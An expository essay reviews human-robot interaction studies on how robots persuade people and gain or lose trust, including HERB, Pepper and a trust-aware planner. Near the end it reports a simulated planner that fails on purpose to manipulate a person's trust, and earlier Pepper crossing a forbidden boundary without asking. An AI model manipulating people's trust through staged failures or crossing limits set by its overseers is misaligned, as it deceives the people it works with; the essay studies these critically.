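Few recent experiments compare giving an instruction with giving a reason. In *More Than Trust* (2024), Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues asked 50 people to rank six messages by how well each would convince them to obey an unfamiliar robot. Five offered some assurance, such as a statistic or background information, and the sixth repeated the instruction. Repetition got the most first places when the robot was leading people out of a fire and when it asked them to unplug another robot's cable. Background information got the most when the robot asked for their ID. But repetition did not have the best average ranking in any of the three scenarios. It seems to appeal strongly to some people and weakly to others, and people may be wrong about what would convince them.

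More often, researchers add a reason to an AI system's recommendation and see whether more people follow it. Their results are mixed:

- In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people were significantly more likely to comply with three AI helpers that gave extra information than with one that gave only its decision.
- In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, and adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation didn't bring their choices significantly closer to it.
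- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had first chosen wrongly could switch to the AI's correct suggestion. With a written explanation, 77% of those without experience of AI did so, compared with 51% of those who had it.

The last result is a reason to be cautious about HERB's 94%. The participants who worked with HERB were new to it and had not seen it make mistakes, so they may have been easier to convince than people who work with a robot every day.

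People can also change their minds for bad reasons. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students who disagreed with a social robot's answer switched to it in 117 of 139 cases after hearing its arguments. They switched about as often when the arguments were wrong. HERB's reason was true within the task's story, but a false one of similar length might have worked just as well.

Commands may teach people less than explanations do, which wouldn't show up in a single carry. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve a board-game puzzle with an AI assistant and then similar puzzles alone. People tended to do better alone if the assistant had explained the position (a correlation of 0.23) and worse if it had given them the next move (−0.24). Both correlations are weak, and people who were struggling may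 have asked for more moves. Still, someone who knows about HERB's camera can work out which way to turn the table in the next room, while someone who has only heard "clockwise" may need another command.

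## Whether people trusted and believed the robot

Nikolaidis and colleagues measured how often people adapted to HERB and asked them to rate how much they trusted it. They did not measure whether people believed what HERB said, so the only evidence about belief comes from participants' comments. Belief can't be inferred from the other two measures, because a person can turn the table HERB's way without believing what it says, perhaps just to finish the job, and can believe one statement without considering the robot trustworthy.

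### The trust ratings

After each carry, participants rated their agreement with "The robot is trustworthy" from 1 to 5. This measure is coarse, because someone who answers 3 may doubt HERB's honesty, its competence with tables, or robots in general.

The researchers predicted that speech would leave trust about the same. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a small or noisy experiment often fails to detect a real difference. They therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the two groups' averages differ by at least some margin. The researchers set that margin at half a point, so the groups count as equivalent only if the data rule out both a drop and a rise of that size.

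The Compliance and Baseline ratings passed this test, but the State-Conveying and Baseline ratings didn't. The researchers concluded that the State-Conveying policy "did not retain human trust", and later in the paper they call this a "loss of trust".

But failing an equivalence test only means that a difference of half a point remains possible, and the researchers report no test showing that trust was lower. Suppose individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point. With about 50 people per group and a correction for three comparisons, two groups would pass the equivalence test only if their averages were within about 0.08 points of each other, and they would differ significantly only if their averages were nearly half a point apart. Any difference in between would be inconclusive. Even if HERB's sentence had no effect on trust, the groups would pass the equivalence test only about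 three times in ten.

The result for commands is better evidence, but like the adaptation rates, it includes people who never heard HERB speak. If only half of the group heard a command, ruling out an average drop of half a point only rules out a drop of one point among those who heard it, so they could still have trusted HERB 0.8 points less.

In the follow-ups, ratings were similar for "I think I know the best way" and "I know the best way". They were higher for the concrete explanation, but not significantly (p = 0.095), which the researchers attributed to the small sample. They may be right, but they treated this inconclusive result as a gain in trust that the sample was too small to confirm, and another inconclusive result as a loss of trust.

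### What people said about HERB

People who heard a command often came up with good reasons for it. One said that HERB "wanted to see the doorway", which was the real reason, although HERB hadn't mentioned it. Others thought it was easier for them to move than for HERB, or that HERB worked more efficiently when pushing the table out. But one person thought "he wanted to be in control".

Participants reacted less favorably to HERB's claim to know best. "He thinks that he knows better than me," one wrote, and another wondered whether HERB had been "programmed to oppose me". After the more confident version, one wrote that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it". Yet 90% of that group adapted, so some probably did what HERB wanted while doubting what it said.

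One person who was given the concrete explanation said they had preferred to go forward until they learned about HERB's camera. This is the clearest sign in the paper that something the robot said changed what a person believed as well as which way they turned the table.

The researchers didn't count the comments. They wrote in the abstract that "many" participants questioned HERB's truthfulness, but in the results section they wrote "some". Participants may also have thought of their reasons after giving in. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspected something similar when they showed 46 people videos of unfamiliar robots making requests. They thought people might be making up stories to justify a decision they had already made or wanted to make. For example, one participant decided that a robot asking for ID must be checking whether visitors were supposed to be there.

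They had deliberately asked people why they would comply instead of whether they trusted the robot. In another of their studies, 47 of 50 people said they would follow a robot during a fire alarm, and one explained that "my only option is to follow", which is compliance without much trust. HERB's partner wasn't in danger, but wanting to finish gave them a reason to switch whether or not they trusted HERB.

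### Could people check the claim, and did it offend them?

Nikolaidis and colleagues offer four explanations for why HERB's claim to know best did worse than a command. People couldn't check the claim, its lack of detail may have offended them, they may not have seen HERB as an authority, or HERB may not have looked human enough.

The concrete explanation counts against the first of these, because it persuaded people even though they couldn't check it either. But it was specific and fitted what they could see of the task, which may matter more than being able to verify it.

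The robot in the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues also persuaded people with a claim they couldn't check. Across the four messages, 47% of participants said they had chosen to use its guidance, but only 38% believed that it would find an exit quickly.

*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) measured trust itself. A robot arm handed people ingredients for two recipes and got one ingredient wrong each time. After the second mistake, it either explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour or promised to do better next time. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust rose from the first recipe to the second by 9.2 points with the promise and 4.5 points with the explanation (p = 0.020). Some of both gains may have come from people getting used to the robot. Still, the promise raised trust more than the specific explanation did, even though it gave no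 information and nobody had a chance to see whether the robot would keep it.

People trusted the robot no less when it said "I know the best way" than when it said "I think I know the best way", and slightly more of them adapted. If HERB's sentence offended people by saying too little, the version without "I think" should have been at least as offensive. People may have minded being overruled more than being told too little.

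Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, tested this kind of conflict with 20 people at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Each participant sat inside a line of red tape, and the experimenters told them that no robot should cross it. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, then had to come closer to scan their work. Every participant experienced four versions, in which Pepper either asked for permission or crossed without asking, with or without giving its reason.

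People trusted Pepper significantly more when it asked (p < 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.491), even though one of the six trust questions was whether the explanation had been helpful, which should have favoured the versions that included one. The set-up probably exaggerated the effect of control, since Pepper broke an explicit rule whenever it didn't ask. Pepper also gave its reason for crossing only after it had crossed. One participant said that an explanation should come before the crossing "or not at all", and another who had heard the reason was "offended" anyway.

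HERB also explains itself only after it has blocked the table. Its commands come just as late, but the word "let's" leaves the person room to refuse, a little like Pepper's question. That could be why people forgave the command more easily than the claim to know best. When the researchers changed just a few of Pepper's words so that it didn't ask, three participants thought it had become less polite or "sassier."

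People trusted Pepper about the same whether or not its question came with a reason. They might therefore trust HERB no more if it combined its request with its reason than if it only made the request, although an experiment with 20 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

### Authority and human likeness

HERB had the same role and appearance in every condition, so authority and human likeness can explain the difference between the sentences only if they matter more when a robot claims to know something than when it asks for something. They could still affect how much people trust HERB overall.

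Nikolaidis and colleagues support the authority explanation by describing how people followed an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm. They cite *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) for this finding, but that study had no fire alarm. Its participants did a sorting and assembly task with a human, a humanlike robot or a machine-like robot, which the experimenters presented as a subordinate, peer or supervisor. According to Karli and colleagues' summary, people did not feel less responsible for the task when the robot was their supervisor, so the study does little to support the authority explanation.

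The evacuation finding comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly as a guide. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and pointed towards a back exit, away from the marked doorway people had entered through (Georgia Tech, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). The researchers suspected that it had become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency.

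Weerawardhana and colleagues are sceptical that this was trust. With smoke in the hallway, people may have felt they had no choice. The experimenters also asked them afterwards whether using the robot meant they trusted it, which could have suggested the idea to them.

Outside an emergency, putting a robot in charge can make it less persuasive. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the robot Pepper suggest answers in difficult memory and attention tasks. Pepper ran the experiment for half of the 32 participants and assisted a human experimenter for the other half. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the assistant was about 60% persuasive with both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded only about 25% of men and 45% of women. With only 16 people in each group, the difference between men and women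 is uncertain, but the overall result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that people didn't accept the robot as a legitimate authority, found it domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy.

HERB's "let's" is closer to the helper's role, so a more commanding manner might make people less willing to follow it. A human authority behind the robot may work better. When Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people to imagine that a specialist had deployed the robot, the share willing to hand over their ID rose from 26% to 38%. Even then, one participant said "the robot could be lying".

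The evidence for human likeness is weaker still. In the first experiment in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), 60 people searched radar images for vehicles while a coach kept urging them to practise longer. After first asking to stop, they continued for about 22 minutes with a human coach, but only about 10 minutes with either a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner. The two robots scored roughly 46 and 0.4 out of 100 for human likeness, yet the time people continued did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.93). Both robots used the same voice and prompts, so humanlike behaviour might still matter. Giving HERB a more humanlike face probably wouldn't have made "I think I know the best way" much more convincing.

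### When the robot is wrong

Since HERB's goal was the better one by design, the experiment can't show what happens when a persuasive robot is wrong.

In Karli and colleagues' cooking experiment, a robot arm acted as a supervisor for some participants and gave them step-by-step instructions. For others, it acted as a subordinate, saying it was still learning and waiting for them to ask for each ingredient. People cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of 35 with the subordinate. In five of those nine trials, they had noticed the mistake and went ahead anyway.

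Before the robot tried to repair trust, trust ratings for the two roles didn't differ significantly (63 and 58 out of 100, p = 0.256). People followed the supervisor's mistakes even though they didn't trust it measurably more, so equal ratings for HERB's Compliance and Baseline policies don't show that its commands are safe. The roles also differed in other ways. People working with the subordinate had to name each ingredient themselves, so they were more likely to notice a wrong one, and the robot had warned them that it needed supervision. Almost all the cooking with wrong ingredients happened in the first round, when the robot didn't admit its mistake. In the second, it said "Oops. I think I made a mistake" after three seconds, and only one person used the wrong ingredient.

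A robot that is sometimes wrong needs people to trust it when it is likely to succeed and to step in when it isn't. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a planner for this, called the trust-POMDP. The planner treats trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and estimates it from the person's actions, much as HERB estimates adaptability.

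In their task, a robot clears three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or take the object themselves, which scores zero. The last column follows from the scores:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of success at which letting it try breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 67% |
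| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 75% |

The model assumes that people who trust the robot more think it is more likely to succeed. If b is the chance of success they expect, they let the robot continue with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × (score for success) + (1 − b) × (score for failure)

Someone who expects the robot to succeed with the wine glass half the time lets it try in only about 5% of cases. For someone who expects success 90% of the time, this rises to 86%. In the data from 222 people used to fit the model, trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high.

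The planner therefore started with the bottles, which people were willing to let the robot handle, and left the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and went for the glass first. The trust-aware robot's teams scored significantly higher, both online with 201 people (p = 0.006) and in the laboratory with 20 (p = 0.004). People stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. The planner did better because it waited until it had earned some trust before reaching for the glass.

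The robot never failed in these experiments, so the more people trusted it, the better. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Letting this robot try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person should take the glass themselves. The researchers also gave the robot the option of failing on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot reached for the fish can first to test whether the person would intervene. If they didn't, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would trust it less and take the glass.

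Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it is weak evidence about real people because the simulated partners behaved exactly as the model assumed. It does show that the most trusted robot isn't necessarily the most useful in a model where trust affects when people intervene.

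Failing on purpose is also an odd way to correct someone's expectations, since it makes the robot look worse with bottles than it is. The planner has no better option because it represents trust as a single number, so it can't account for a person who trusts the robot with bottles but not with glasses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their robot arm also couldn't speak. A robot like HERB could tell the person that it usually drops glasses. That would be more honest and wouldn't make the robot look worse with bottles, but it would work only if the person believed the robot.
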